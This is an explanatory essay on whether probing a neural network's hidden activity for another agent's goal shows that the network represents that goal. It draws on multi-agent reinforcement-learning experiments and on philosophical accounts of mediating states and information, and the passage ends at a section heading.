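# Does decoding another agent's goal from a neural network show that the network represents that goal?

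## The question, and the four claims it runs together

An artificial neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple arithmetic, with settings that come from training rather than from a programmer. Nobody writes down what the numbers inside a trained network stand for. To find out, researchers record those numbers while the network runs and train a much smaller program, called a probe or decoder, to predict something from them, such as a word's part of speech or where another agent in the same environment is heading. If the probe predicts well, they often conclude that the network represents the thing predicted. The question of whether that conclusion follows also arises in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind.

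In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three simulated agents to spread out over three landmarks. They then trained a classifier to predict, from the internal activity of one agent's network, which landmark another agent would occupy at the end. The classifier was right 50 to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for blind guessing. They concluded that such agents "indeed learn to model intentions of other agents". In their introduction, they reason that if one can predict the others' final landmark early on, one can claim that the agents represent information about the others' goals, and hence that the agents infer the others' intentions to some extent.

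Later work reasons similarly. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, decoded from an agent's memory how fast its partner was at two kitchen tasks, and took this as evidence that the agent had formed an internal representation of the partner's abilities. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) concludes from probe accuracy that parts of a language model that also takes in video implicitly encode what other characters believe. Neuroscientists made this kind of inference earlier. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argued against what they called the "decoder's dictum", the claim that if one can decode information from patterns of neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the patterns represent.

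### Hidden activity and how a probe reads it

In the landmark task, each agent's network receives 14 numbers at every moment (the agent's own velocity and position, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents) and outputs five, which control the agent's movement. Two layers of 128 units lie between input and output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it and passes the result through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed, while the units' values change with every new input. These values are the network's activations, or hidden activity, where "hidden" means only that they are neither input nor output. A researcher can read every activation exactly, which nobody can do with a brain. Ritchie and colleagues point out that a typical brain scan measures tissue in blocks larger than the columns of cells that code the orientation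 of a line.

At any moment, the activity of a layer is a list of 128 numbers. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a network in two at the layer of interest. The upstream part turns an input *s* into an activation *h*(*s*), and the downstream part turns *h*(*s*) into the output. A probe is a third function that takes the same *h*(*s*) and predicts some property of the input. Its output does not feed back into the network. If one recorded the activity and then deleted the downstream part, the probe's accuracy would not change.

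Most probes are linear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, gives the form:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *W* a table of weights, *b* a short list of constants, and *g* a function that turns the resulting scores into a prediction. With 128 units and three landmarks, *W* has 3 × 128 entries and *b* has three, so the probe computes one weighted sum for each landmark and picks the landmark with the highest score. To train the probe, the researcher runs the finished network through many episodes, labels each record of activity with the landmark the partner reached, and adjusts *W* and *b*, but not the network, until the predictions fit the labels as well as they can. The probe is restricted to weighted sums to limit how much it can compute on its own, since a sufficiently powerful classifier could work out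 the correct landmark from almost any input.

A probe with several hundred adjustable numbers can also fit chance patterns in the episodes it was trained on, so researchers test it on data held out from training. Matiisen and colleagues recorded 4,000 episodes, set aside a random quarter as a test set, and reported accuracy only on that quarter. Ritchie and colleagues explain that brain-imaging researchers usually rotate the split, so that each portion of the data serves once as the test set, and average the results.

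A probe's accuracy means little unless we know how often a guess would be right. Chance is one in three if partners end at each of three landmarks equally often, but it can be far higher if they favor one. Under the first training method that Matiisen and colleagues tried, one agent went to the same landmark in 99% of successful episodes, so a classifier could score almost perfectly by always naming that landmark, without using the hidden activity. They switched to a method that evened out these preferences before measuring the 50 to 70% accuracy. A second probe can also serve as the baseline. Mon-Williams and colleagues compared their probe with one trained on random data and found no difference at the start of an episode, before the agent had seen its partner do anything. Calling a property decodable therefore means that a stated kind of probe predicts it better than a stated baseline,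 on data the probe did not train on. A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success, because the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

### Vehicle and content, goal and intention

The word "representation" covers two things that philosophers keep apart. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a city map, the ink is the vehicle and the layout of the streets is the content. Only the vehicle has causal effects, and its content makes sense of them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that neural network researchers blur the two by using "feature" sometimes for a unit or a direction in activity space and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge.

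A probing experiment offers a candidate vehicle and a candidate content. The candidate vehicle is the set of directions in activity space that the probe's weights pick out or, for Harding, the whole pattern of activations across a task's inputs. The candidate content comes from the labels, which the researcher chose. Matiisen and colleagues used the landmark where the partner ended up as the label. They could have used the landmark nearest to the partner at each moment instead, and the same procedure would have produced a probe for that, quite possibly a good one.

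The labels raise a second issue, which is how goals differ from intentions and from the places agents reach. The title of their paper refers to intentions, which they explain as "specific aims or goals". A goal is the outcome at which an agent's actions are directed. *Flexible Goal Attribution* quotes a functional definition from the philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly, in which an outcome is the goal of some movements if the movements occur in order to bring it about. That definition doesn't mention a mind. An intention is a mental state in which the agent is committed to an outcome, and on Bratman's (1987) account it belongs to a partial plan that organises what the agent does over time. One can therefore track another agent's goal without attributing any intention to it. A goal can also differ from the place the agent reaches. If an agent heads for one landmark,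 finds it occupied and settles for another, the label records only the second landmark, which was not the agent's goal when it set out.

### The four claims

Between the probe's accuracy and the conclusion that an agent represents its partner's goal lie four separate claims, each of which adds something to the one before:

1. The partner's goal is decodable from a hidden state, so the state carries information about that goal.
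2. The network uses that information.
3. What the network uses is information about the partner's goal, and not about something else that happens to go along with it.
4. A state of which all this is true is a representation of the partner's goal.

For short, these are the information claim, the use claim, the aboutness claim and the representation claim. One can accept any of them and reject the next without contradiction, and people disagree about how many of them a successful probe supports.

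It is easy for a state to carry information about something. The two only need to be statistically dependent, as smoke and fire are, whether or not anything uses the dependence. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that a person's heart rate carries information in this sense about how excited the person is. A great many states inside any network that receives a rich input also carry information about something in this sense.

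A system can also carry information in a usable form without using it. Baker and colleagues imagine a rat that looks for food in a maze while its brain carries detailed information about the texture of the walls. Other brain areas may be able to read that information easily, yet it may make no difference to where the rat turns. A network can likewise hold what the 2026 review calls "leftover" information from earlier processing. Researchers easily overlook the difference between usable information and information that is used. Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), notes that some of them take a linear probe to reveal the features that the model itself uses, and warns that such interpretations are not all equally well supported. It is also possible to use a state without using the information in it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of someone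 who wipes up spilled milk with a map of Toronto, which uses the map but not its information about the streets.

Even if the network uses the information, it remains open which information that is, because a state that correlates with one thing nearly always correlates with others. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cell could be registering an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a bit of texture, and correlation alone can't show which. In the landmark task, a partner's destination correlates with the partner's current position. It also correlates with the agent's own destination, since agents who succeed end up at different landmarks. A probe could predict the partner's goal to some degree from a state that tracked either of these.

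Whether the representation claim is true depends partly on what "representation" means. Many machine-learning researchers call any intermediate activation a representation, which makes the claim trivially true of every hidden layer. Harding and Yetman use the term as philosophers of cognitive science do, for something that helps to explain what a system does. Even in this sense, the requirements vary. Ritchie and colleagues require only that a state carry information and play its role in the system because of that information. This is close to what Arthur Markman and Eric Dietrich call a "mediating state", an internal state whose information the system uses in pursuing its goals. Harding also requires that the state could in principle be wrong about its object, and Yetman that using it should enable behaviour that holds up when conditions change a little.

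### What each claim predicts

These distinctions matter because the four claims predict different behaviour. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of networks that control robots from images and instructions, separates three tests that show the differences. A property is weakly decodable if the probe works on new data of the same kind as its training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still works after the researcher alters the inputs on which the property depends. It is steerable if changing the hidden state along the direction the probe has found changes the network's decisions accordingly. For a probe that computes a single score *w*·*h* + *b* from the hidden state *h*, adding *αw* to *h* raises the score by *α*‖*w*‖², so a researcher can set the score to any chosen value and observe what the network does next.

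The information claim implies only weak decodability. The probe should stay accurate in further episodes of the same kind, which is enough for some purposes. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) uses probes to forecast when an AI agent will need something from its memory, as the basis for a program that manages that memory, and describes its claims as "predictive rather than causal". Such forecasts don't show what would happen if the agent faced a different kind of task, or if someone altered the state that the probe reads.

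The use claim has consequences for what happens when the agent's internal states are altered. If the landmark agent relies on information about where its partner will end up, erasing that information should make it coordinate worse. If erasing it changes nothing, the agent was not relying on it there. But a drop in performance would not show which information the agent had lost. Testing that requires situations where the goal differs from what usually accompanies it, such as when a partner starts beside landmark 1 but heads for landmark 2. If the state is about the goal, it should correspond to landmark 2. And if a researcher sets the state to the value that normally goes with a partner heading for landmark 2, the agent should go to a different landmark. Yetman quotes the philosopher Rosa Cao, who says that behaviour downstream should change in "intelligible ways relating to the putative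 content", so it would not be enough for the agent merely to jitter.

Harding's version of the representation claim also lets us predict what kind of mistakes the network will make. Suppose the agent collides with its partner at landmark 2. If the agent's hidden state misrepresented the partner as heading for landmark 1, then going to landmark 2 was reasonable given that error, and correcting the error in the hidden state and changing nothing else should send the agent elsewhere.

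## An experiment that decoded where other agents would go

The experiment dates from 2018, and its networks are very small by today's standards. Matiisen and colleagues, who ran it, later told a reviewer that, to their knowledge, nobody before them had shown empirically that neural networks represent other agents' intentions. The experiment is simple enough to follow from input to output, which makes it easier to see what the probe's success depends on.

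### The task and what the agents receive

In each episode, the three agents have 25 time steps to spread out over the landmarks. The reward at each step falls as the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent grows, and each collision lowers it further. The best arrangement therefore has one agent on each landmark, and any agent can take any landmark. The reward doesn't depend on predicting where a partner will go, so any information about partners' destinations in the hidden layers is a by-product of learning to share out the landmarks.

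The 14 numbers each agent receives include its partners' relative positions but not their velocities. The network has no memory, so it can't work out a partner's direction from successive positions. Suppose a partner is slowing down beside landmark 1 in one episode and passing through the same spot on its way to landmark 2 in another. If everything else is equal, the hidden activity at that moment is identical in both episodes. In a longer version of the paper, published in December 2022, Matiisen and colleagues concede that working from a single observation makes this kind of intention reading "rather simplistic", but consider it a necessary building block for reading more complex intentions.

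The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. In the training method, MADDPG, each agent has a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward from the observations and actions of all three agents. The critic is used only during training, to guide updates to the network that chooses actions. The partners' actions therefore affected what each agent learned, although no agent ever received a label for a partner's destination.

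### Reading out the destinations

After 100,000 training episodes, Matiisen and colleagues froze the networks. They then recorded the observations, the activity of both hidden layers and the actions over 4,000 more episodes. They trained a separate linear readout for each of the 25 steps, so the readout for step 3 was trained to predict the final landmark from activity at step 3 alone. For comparison, they also trained readouts on the raw observations and on the actions.

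The figure of 50 to 70% comes from the first hidden layer. Matiisen and colleagues got lower accuracy from the second hidden layer and the raw observation, and close to the 33% chance level from the actions. Accuracy from the first layer was above chance even at the first step, possibly because agents tend to go to the closest landmark, and it rose during the episode. An agent's own destination was generally easier to decode than its partners'. The 2022 version used four portions of the data in turn as the test set and found 55 to 80% accuracy for the first layer.

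The network computes its hidden layers from the observation, so they can't contain any information about the partners that the observation lacks. But a linear readout can't calculate distances from coordinates, so it can't determine from the raw observation which landmark is closest to a partner. Each unit in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum and sets it to zero if it is negative. Because this step is nonlinear, a linear readout of the layer can express relations between positions that a linear readout of the coordinates can't. Matiisen and colleagues infer that the agents had learned a transformation that makes the partners' destinations more explicit.

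The researchers suggest that the second layer has more to do with choosing the action and so loses some of this information. That is plausible, but the accuracies don't show which of two explanations for the drop is right. The network may use the partner's likely destination to choose its own and then no longer need it, or the second layer may discard information that never affected the choice.

Even at the last step, when the label is simply the landmark the partner is covering, the readout did not reach 100% accuracy. Matiisen and colleagues propose that an agent only needs to work out whether its own intended landmark will be free, not which partner is going to which of the others. If they are right, the agent may not need the information the probe was trained to find. A state that tracked only whether the agent's own landmark was free could still help a probe predict the partner's landmark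 better than chance.

### Landmark preferences and unfamiliar partners

Agents trained with unmodified MADDPG settled into habits. To test whether they could break these habits, Matiisen and colleagues put one trained agent with two "Sheldon" agents, each of which goes straight to its own fixed landmark. This leaves one landmark free. The table shows the results of one training run. An episode succeeds if the agents cover all three landmarks.

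| Agent and measure | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: how often it ended there | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Agent 1: success if only this landmark was free | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2: how often it ended there | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent 2: success if only this landmark was free | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3: how often it ended there | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Agent 3: success if only this landmark was free | 5% | 2% | 78% |

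The rows on where an agent ended up count only the 48% of episodes in which the three trained agents covered one landmark each. When the free landmark was an agent's favourite, the group succeeded more than 48% of the time, because Sheldon agents always cover their landmarks. When the free landmark was one the agent almost never chose, success fell to between 2 and 5%. An agent that worked out where its partners were going, and acted on it, should have taken the free landmark far more often.

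The same habits would have let a probe succeed without using the hidden activity. These habits could form because each partner's position always occupied the same places in the list of 14 numbers. An agent could learn that the partner listed first nearly always takes landmark 2, whatever that partner is doing. Matiisen and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of the agents at the start of every training episode and did their main decoding on agents trained this way.

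The success rates of 2 to 5% come from the unshuffled agents and the decoding accuracy of 50 to 70% from the shuffled ones, so the two results together do not show that the agents carried information about their partners' goals but could not act on it. Over five training runs, Matiisen and colleagues found that shuffled agents covered all the landmarks in 43% of episodes with each other and 40% with Sheldon agents, compared with 55% and 31% for unshuffled agents. Shuffling seems to have reduced performance somewhat among familiar partners and made the agents less dependent on them.

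The shuffled agents' steadier performance shows that they could cope with partners they had not trained with, but not that they predicted where those partners would go. An agent can also succeed by avoiding occupied landmarks. The shuffled agents collided about ten times as often with Sheldon agents as with each other. Some of that increase may be because Sheldon agents head straight for their spot and don't move out of anyone's way.

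### The conclusion and a reviewer's objection

Matiisen and colleagues concluded that the agents model each other's intentions and that linear readouts are a good technique for examining a trained network. The 2022 version describes the procedure as a "method for confirming intention modeling". In both versions, they varied the training method and the partners but never changed the hidden activity to see what the agent would do. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that the hidden activity contains information about other agents' goals, but it doesn't test whether the agent uses that information.

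One reviewer of the 2022 version called it "a very big claim" that hidden layers provide clear information about other agents' intentions. The reviewer asked for cross-validation, statistical analysis or more complex scenarios, and suggested replacing the word "intentions". Matiisen and colleagues added the rotating test sets and a significance test against 33%. They kept the word and defined an intention as a plan to cover a specific landmark.

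The added statistics make it very unlikely that the decoding succeeded by chance. But 33% is an easy baseline to beat if the agents kept some of their old preferences, which is how Matiisen and colleagues explain why decoding from the observations and actions gave slightly more than 33%. Comparing the first hidden layer with the raw observation gives better evidence than comparing it with 33%, because leftover preferences could help decoding from both. Neither comparison is evidence about whether the agent used the information.

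### Predicting other cars

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) later applied similar methods to networks that drive simulated cars. They studied one network trained to imitate recorded drivers, one trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, a network that predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. They divided the area around the car into a grid of 64 cells and trained linear probes to predict which cell another vehicle would occupy one, two, three and four seconds later. Probes trained on the raw input served as the baseline. The probes were trained to predict positions a few seconds ahead, not goals. The paper's list of inputs for the first two networks also already includes the other vehicles' goal coordinates.

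The probes did slightly better on hidden activity than on raw input. Jeon and colleagues scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 100% that penalises both false alarms and misses, and averaged it over the cells so that the most common ones would not dominate. For the imitating network, the score for other agents' future positions stayed below 10%. Its advantage over raw input peaked at about 7 percentage points for predictions one second ahead. At the same amount of training, the advantage was less than 2 points for predictions four seconds ahead. Probes for the car's own future position scored above 50%. As in the landmark agents, information about others was easier to read from earlier layers than from later ones.

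The results for the reinforcement-learning network are hard to reconcile with treating decodability as a measure of how well a network models others. When Jeon and colleagues increased its training from 1,000 to 10,000 scenes, its rate of collisions with other vehicles fell from 6% to 2.3%. Over the same range, the probe's advantage over raw input in predicting where other cars would be four seconds later fell from nearly 7 points to slightly below zero. They suggest that the network increasingly focused on the near future.

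High average accuracy could also hide failures at the moments that matter most. Before collisions, the probe's signal for the area close to the car became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. In another test, Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles, which should have made driving easier, but the networks drove off the road more often. So the networks' driving did depend on the other cars, but apparently not only to avoid them.

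Jeon and colleagues also altered the hidden activity, which the landmark study had not done. They changed the early-layer activity for one surrounding vehicle by adding the direction that the probe associated with a chosen future position. They then used a second probe, on a later layer, to read the driving network's plan for its own car. In some cases the chosen position was in the car's path, to test whether the plan would change, and in others it corrected a mistaken prediction. The intervention succeeded in 37 of 58 cases for the reinforcement-learning network, 36 of 59 for the imitating network and 40 of 64 for SMART.

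This is evidence that the information the first probe decodes, or something close to it, affects later processing in the network. But Jeon and colleagues again measured the outcome with a probe, and did not test whether the car then drove differently. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language-model agents, gives a reason to let the interaction continue after an intervention. When several agents interact, one altered action changes the history that all later decisions depend on, so measuring a single output may miss most of the effect.

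### Information that emerges and information that is trained for

In the landmark task, information about partners emerged from training on the reward alone. The same happened in the kitchen agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues, although there the probe tested for a partner's speed at each task, not its goal. These agents had a memory, and some could choose which task their partner worked on. Speed was easiest to decode from agents that had trained with many different partners and could assign them tasks. It was much harder to decode from agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign them tasks.

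That pattern suggests that agents retain more information about a partner when they can use it. But in one comparison, agents had trained with a single partner whose speed never changed, and the probe could still read new partners' speeds from their memory, with accuracy rising during the episode. These agents had encountered no differences between partners in training, so it's hard to see how training could have taught them to track those differences. The information may simply have been a by-product of remembering recent events. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not alter the hidden states. As future work, they propose copying an agent's final memory into a new episode with the same partner to see whether the agent adapts faster.

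One can also train a network to predict a partner's intentions directly. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, did this in the same kitchen game, for agents that must cooperate with partners they have never met. Their networks receive labels for up to 44 "intentions", such as picking up an onion from the pile. For each label, training minimises the penalty

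$$-\left[c\log\hat{c} + (1-c)\log(1-\hat{c})\right]$$

where *c* is 1 if the partner has that intention and 0 if it does not, and *ĉ* is the probability the network assigns to it. If *c* is 1, the penalty is −log *ĉ*, which shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident of the right answer. The landmark agents' reward has no counterpart to *c*. When someone decodes a partner's intention from a network trained with this penalty, they have found out that the training worked. Nothing follows about whether agents trained only to do a task would come to carry the same information.

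Ni and colleagues also designed the system to use these predictions. They sorted the training partners into groups with similar strategies and trained one policy, a rule for choosing actions, to work well with each group. They then trained one intention predictor per group and another on all the groups together. When a new partner appears, the system finds the group predictor whose outputs have so far been closest to those of the general predictor and uses that group's policy. In fully observable kitchens, this system did at least as well as a single all-purpose policy in six of seven layouts. Removing the selection step lowered scores.

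So the system does use the predictions, but to classify the partner's style of play rather than to plan around the partner's present goal. Ni and colleagues also tried replacing the 44 intentions with the game's six basic actions, such as moving in one direction. Average scores were similar, though slightly higher with the intentions. The system can evidently get most of its benefit from predicting what the partner will do next, without anything one would ordinarily call a goal.

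### Trying to change a decoded goal

To find out whether an agent never trained on such labels relies on a partner's goal, a researcher would have to decode the goal, change it inside the agent and let the episode continue. Researchers have done the equivalent for an agent's own plans in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) used a probe to find the agent's plan, then measured how often editing that plan changed the agent's action to match. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) made edits that discouraged the agent from planning a shortcut, then decoded the new plan. Sokoban has one player, so there was no partner's goal to decode.

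There seems to be no peer-reviewed experiment of this kind on a partner's goal, but an informal blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, describes an attempt. Two agents start at the bottom of a small grid and must reach separate goals at the ends of three corridors without colliding. Each agent is given its own goal but not the other's. Unlike the landmark agents, they have a memory, so they can gather evidence from how a partner moves. A linear probe for the partner's target corridor scored at chance at the start (F1 of 0.344) and reached 0.903 by the fifth step.

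The blogger then scaled the probe's weights for a particular corridor to match the size of the hidden state and added them to that state during a live episode. Although decoding had worked far better here than in the landmark task, writing the decoded goal back into the network shifted the probabilities of the agent's next actions only slightly and did not change its longer-term behaviour. The shift was larger than the one produced by a random vector only for the right-hand corridor, where it was 1.35 times as large.

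The agent may still have been using its partner's goal. The blogger points out that the direction that best predicts the goal may not be the one that affects the rest of the network. The agent also kept observing its partner after the edit, and those observations may have overwritten the inserted goal. Because the two agents shared one set of weights, the blogger also suspects that the decodable goal could be an artefact of that sharing rather than something the agent inferred by watching its partner. Testing this would require training agents with separate networks, which the blogger names as a next step.

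## What a mediating state is

The blogger's edits did not show whether the grid agent used its partner's goal. If it did not, the decodable state was not a "mediating state", because that term covers only information that a system uses. Markman and Dietrich (2000) developed the term in *In Defense of Representation* to settle an argument about whether psychology and artificial intelligence need the idea of representation at all.

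### A definition meant for both sides

In the 1990s, several researchers argued that they do not. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that navigated without storing an extensive description of their surroundings. The psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith attributed changes in how infants step to leg weight and other physical factors, rather than to stored rules for walking. A common example on this side was James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine from running too fast. As the engine speeds up, the governor spins faster and the balls on its arms rise, which moves the arms and closes a valve to reduce the steam. The engine then slows and the balls drop. The governor does this without storing rules or a record of earlier speeds.

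Markman and Dietrich accept this description, but point out that the governor's speed carries information about the engine and that the arms and levers use that information. In their view, the governor lacks only some properties people associate with representations. They compare the dispute to ornithologists disagreeing about whether eagles exist. If they all agree that birds exist, they can study the birds and ask whether any deserve to be called eagles. In this comparison, mediating states are the birds and representations are the eagles. *In Defense of Representation as Mediation* (Markman and Dietrich, 1998), an earlier version of the argument, presented mediating states as common ground for two sides that had been talking past each other.

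Chemero (2001), in *Dynamical explanation and mental representations*, replied that many researchers who treat cognition as a dynamical system, whose state changes continuously according to equations, reject representations altogether. This counts against the claim that everyone accepts mediating states, but one can still use the definition to examine a particular agent.

### The four conditions

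By a system, Markman and Dietrich mean anything that uses information in an attempt to satisfy its goals. A system needs feedback, since otherwise it couldn't determine whether it had reached those goals. Its goal states are the conditions it works towards, and its information states correspond, within some margin, to how the environment actually is. They give four conditions for a mediating state, each necessary and together sufficient:

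1. There is an entity with changing internal states, some of which are goal states.
2. There is an environment outside the entity, which also changes.
3. Informational relations hold between the states inside and the states outside, and information flows both into the system and back out.
4. Processes inside the system act on the internal states and respond to them, and this allows the system to satisfy its goals.

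The curvature of the metal strip in a thermostat is a mediating state. The strip is made of two metals and bends as the temperature changes, so its curvature carries information about the room's temperature. The bending switches the heater on or off, which changes the room's temperature and bends the strip again. The thermostat's goal is the temperature set on its dial, though it has no awareness of this goal.

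Without the use condition, the definition would count too many things as mediating states. A sunburn carries information about how long someone has been in the sun, but the body doesn't use the redness of the skin to achieve anything. Markman and Dietrich also want to exclude an eardrum's vibration, which carries information about sounds, because the eardrum is merely a transducer, a part that converts one form of energy into another.

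It is less clear that the condition excludes the eardrum. When a person turns towards a voice, the turn depends on the eardrum's vibration, and processes further along the auditory pathway act on that vibration. Markman and Dietrich presumably mean that the person uses the information that later states carry, but they give no rule for where conversion ends and use begins. The same problem arises for the first hidden layer of the landmark agents, which converts coordinates into a form that the next layer can work with. The philosopher William Ramsey objects more broadly that mediating between input and output is not enough to make a state a representation.

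### Five properties a mediating state may have

The four conditions do not specify what form a mediating state takes. Markman and Dietrich discuss five properties that a mediating state may also have, and argue that each is needed to explain some kinds of thinking but not others.

A state is enduring if it outlasts the situation that produced it. The governor's speed doesn't endure, and neither do a network's activations, which each new input replaces. The weights endure, and a network couldn't learn without them. A state is discrete if it has separate parts that a process can pick out. Markman and Dietrich illustrate this with a program from the 1990s that placed words in a space of about 300 dimensions. It chose synonyms by finding the nearest word, and did about as well as foreign speakers of English. Markman and Dietrich expected it to have trouble with antonyms, because "up" and "down"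 lie close together and differ in just one respect, which a single measure of distance can't isolate.

In a compositional state, parts fill roles, so "The Giants beat the Jets" means something different from "The Jets beat the Giants". An abstract state applies across many situations, as a general rule of logic does. A rule-governed process uses a rule, whereas the governor only behaves in a way that a rule could describe.

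A probe can succeed whether or not the network's state has most of these properties. Suppose one readout of a landmark agent's activity predicts that partner A will take landmark 1, and another predicts that partner B will take landmark 2. The activity might have separate components for each partner and each landmark, which the network could recombine. Or it might be an unstructured pattern from which both readouts happen to work.

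Markman and Dietrich are inconsistent about whether a mediating state with none of the five properties is a representation. Their comparison with birds and eagles implies that representations are a narrower class than mediating states. But in their conclusion, they write that there seems to be nothing more to being a representation than being a mediating state. They also say that no theoretical point depends on the label.

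### Information that cannot be false

The third condition depends on what counts as information, for which Markman and Dietrich turn to the philosopher Fred Dretske. The mathematical theory of communication measures how much information a channel transmits on average. Dretske wanted to say what a single signal tells its receiver. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, says that a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

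$$P(s\text{ is }F \mid r,k)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s\text{ is }F \mid k)<1$$

where *k* is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if, given the reading, it is certain that there is some. If the driver knew that already, the reading adds nothing. The dependence must also be lawful. A thermometer carries information about the room it is in, but not about another room that happens to be at the same temperature.

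This is much stricter than statistical dependence. Dretske requires a probability of 1 for three reasons. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that *s* is *F* (at 0.91) and the information that *s* is *G* (at 0.91) but not that *s* is both, because the probability of both could be below 0.9. Second, information could be lost in copying. If *C* makes *B* 91% likely and *B* makes *A* 91% likely, *C* may make *A* only about 83% likely (0.91 × 0.91), so *C* would not carry the information about *A* even though each step met the threshold. Dretske calls the rule that copies preserve information the "xerox principle". Third, he thinks information should be enough for knowledge, and someone who draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red and six white balls doesn't know from those odds alone that it is red.

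On this definition, information cannot be false, which makes mistakes hard to explain. Markman and Dietrich imagine someone who wakes at night, thinks they see their dog lying in the bedroom, and discovers in the morning that it was a pile of clothes. The judgement "that's my dog" cannot have carried the information that the dog was there, because the dog was not there. Dretske accounts for mistakes by identifying the content of a belief with the kind of information that the underlying structure developed to carry during learning. A particular instance of the structure can then fail to carry that information.

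Markman and Dietrich instead divide the process of recognition into levels. At the bottom are features such as edges in the pattern of light on the retina. Let *D*\* be a set of active low-level features sufficient for recognising a dog, and *E*\* the environmental conditions that activate them. They then require

$$P(E^{*}\mid D^{*})=1$$

In dim light, the clothes did produce the edges, so the low-level features were correct. The mistake arises in the higher states, for ears, a snout and finally a dog, which get information from the level below with a probability of less than 1.

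Markman and Dietrich define *E*\* as whatever conditions caused the features to become active, so we learn very little about the world from the equation. The equation may still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists drugs and implanted electrodes among the things that could activate a mental representation, and these might activate a low-level feature when there is no edge in view. The repair also abandons the xerox principle, since information now degrades as it passes to higher states. Markman and Dietrich admit they have no complete theory of how those states inherit it, and suggest that the states' functional role, meaning their relations to one another, keeps them coordinated with the environment.

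A further problem is what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If both dogs and piles of clothes activate the higher state, the probabilities alone don't explain why the state misrepresents the clothes as a dog, rather than correctly representing that there is a dog or a pile of clothes.

The landmark agents fit the picture of levels fairly well. They receive exact coordinates, while anything they contain about where a partner will finish is probabilistic. The same hidden activity can precede different destinations, so by Dretske's standard it often doesn't carry the information that a partner will end at landmark 1. It may do so by Markman and Dietrich's looser standard for higher states, but they set no minimum reliability, so it is hard to say whether 50 to 70% accuracy would be enough.

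### The landmark agents, condition by condition

The environment is the easiest condition to check. The partners move, and they are outside the agent's network, even though they exist only in a simulation. This sets the landmark agents apart from most computational models in 2000. Markman and Dietrich remark that the vast majority of AI systems had no true mediating states, because their data structures did not correspond to anything relevant outside the system, though they name Brooks's robots as a possible exception. Like those robots, the landmark agents have inputs that track objects, and their actions change how those objects are arranged.

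Information flows both ways, as the third condition requires. We can establish the outward flow from the task description alone, because an agent's movements change what its partners observe. A program that labels a photograph and then stops would fail this condition, although researchers often probe such programs. The decoding result adds evidence only about the inward flow. To the extent that the readout beats its baselines, the result supports the claim that hidden activity carries information about partners' destinations.

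It is harder to decide whether the agents have goal states. The trained agent works without the critic or any reward, and no known part of its network holds a desired arrangement to compare with the actual one. Markman and Dietrich allow goals to be implicit, not represented anywhere in the system, although this is hard to reconcile with their requirement that the internal states include goal states. If we accept implicit goals, the agents probably qualify, because training shaped their weights so that their actions tend to bring agents and landmarks together, and each new observation reflects the effect of the last move.

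But the reward function doesn't settle which goal the agents have. The unshuffled agent that almost always went to landmark 3 behaved more as if its goal were to occupy that landmark than to cover all three. An agent with the narrower goal would have little use for its partners' destinations, except to avoid collisions. So we have to decide what an agent's goals are before we can judge whether information helps it achieve them.

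An explicit goal state should steer the agent. Matiisen and colleagues decoded the agent's own destination from its network's activity, but this shows only that the activity predicts where the agent will end up. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls states that shape what a system does "directive" and notes that philosophers have mostly written about states that describe the world. She treats the question of when a directive state is also a representation as a separate one.

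The decoding experiment doesn't test the remaining condition, the use condition. The second hidden layer acts on the activity of the first, but it may not use the information about partners that the probe found there. The failure to decode partners' destinations from the agents' actions doesn't show whether the network uses that information either. The actions are accelerations in various directions, and a leftward acceleration is little evidence of which landmark any agent is heading for without the landmarks' positions.

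Markman and Dietrich raise a similar doubt about the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's proposal that the idea of a cup consists of many small features, with different ones active in different contexts. They object that he doesn't say what activates the features or which processes use them, and that without such processes there is "at best only potential for representation". The same objection applies to the decoded destinations of the landmark agents.

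### Mediating states and causal mediators

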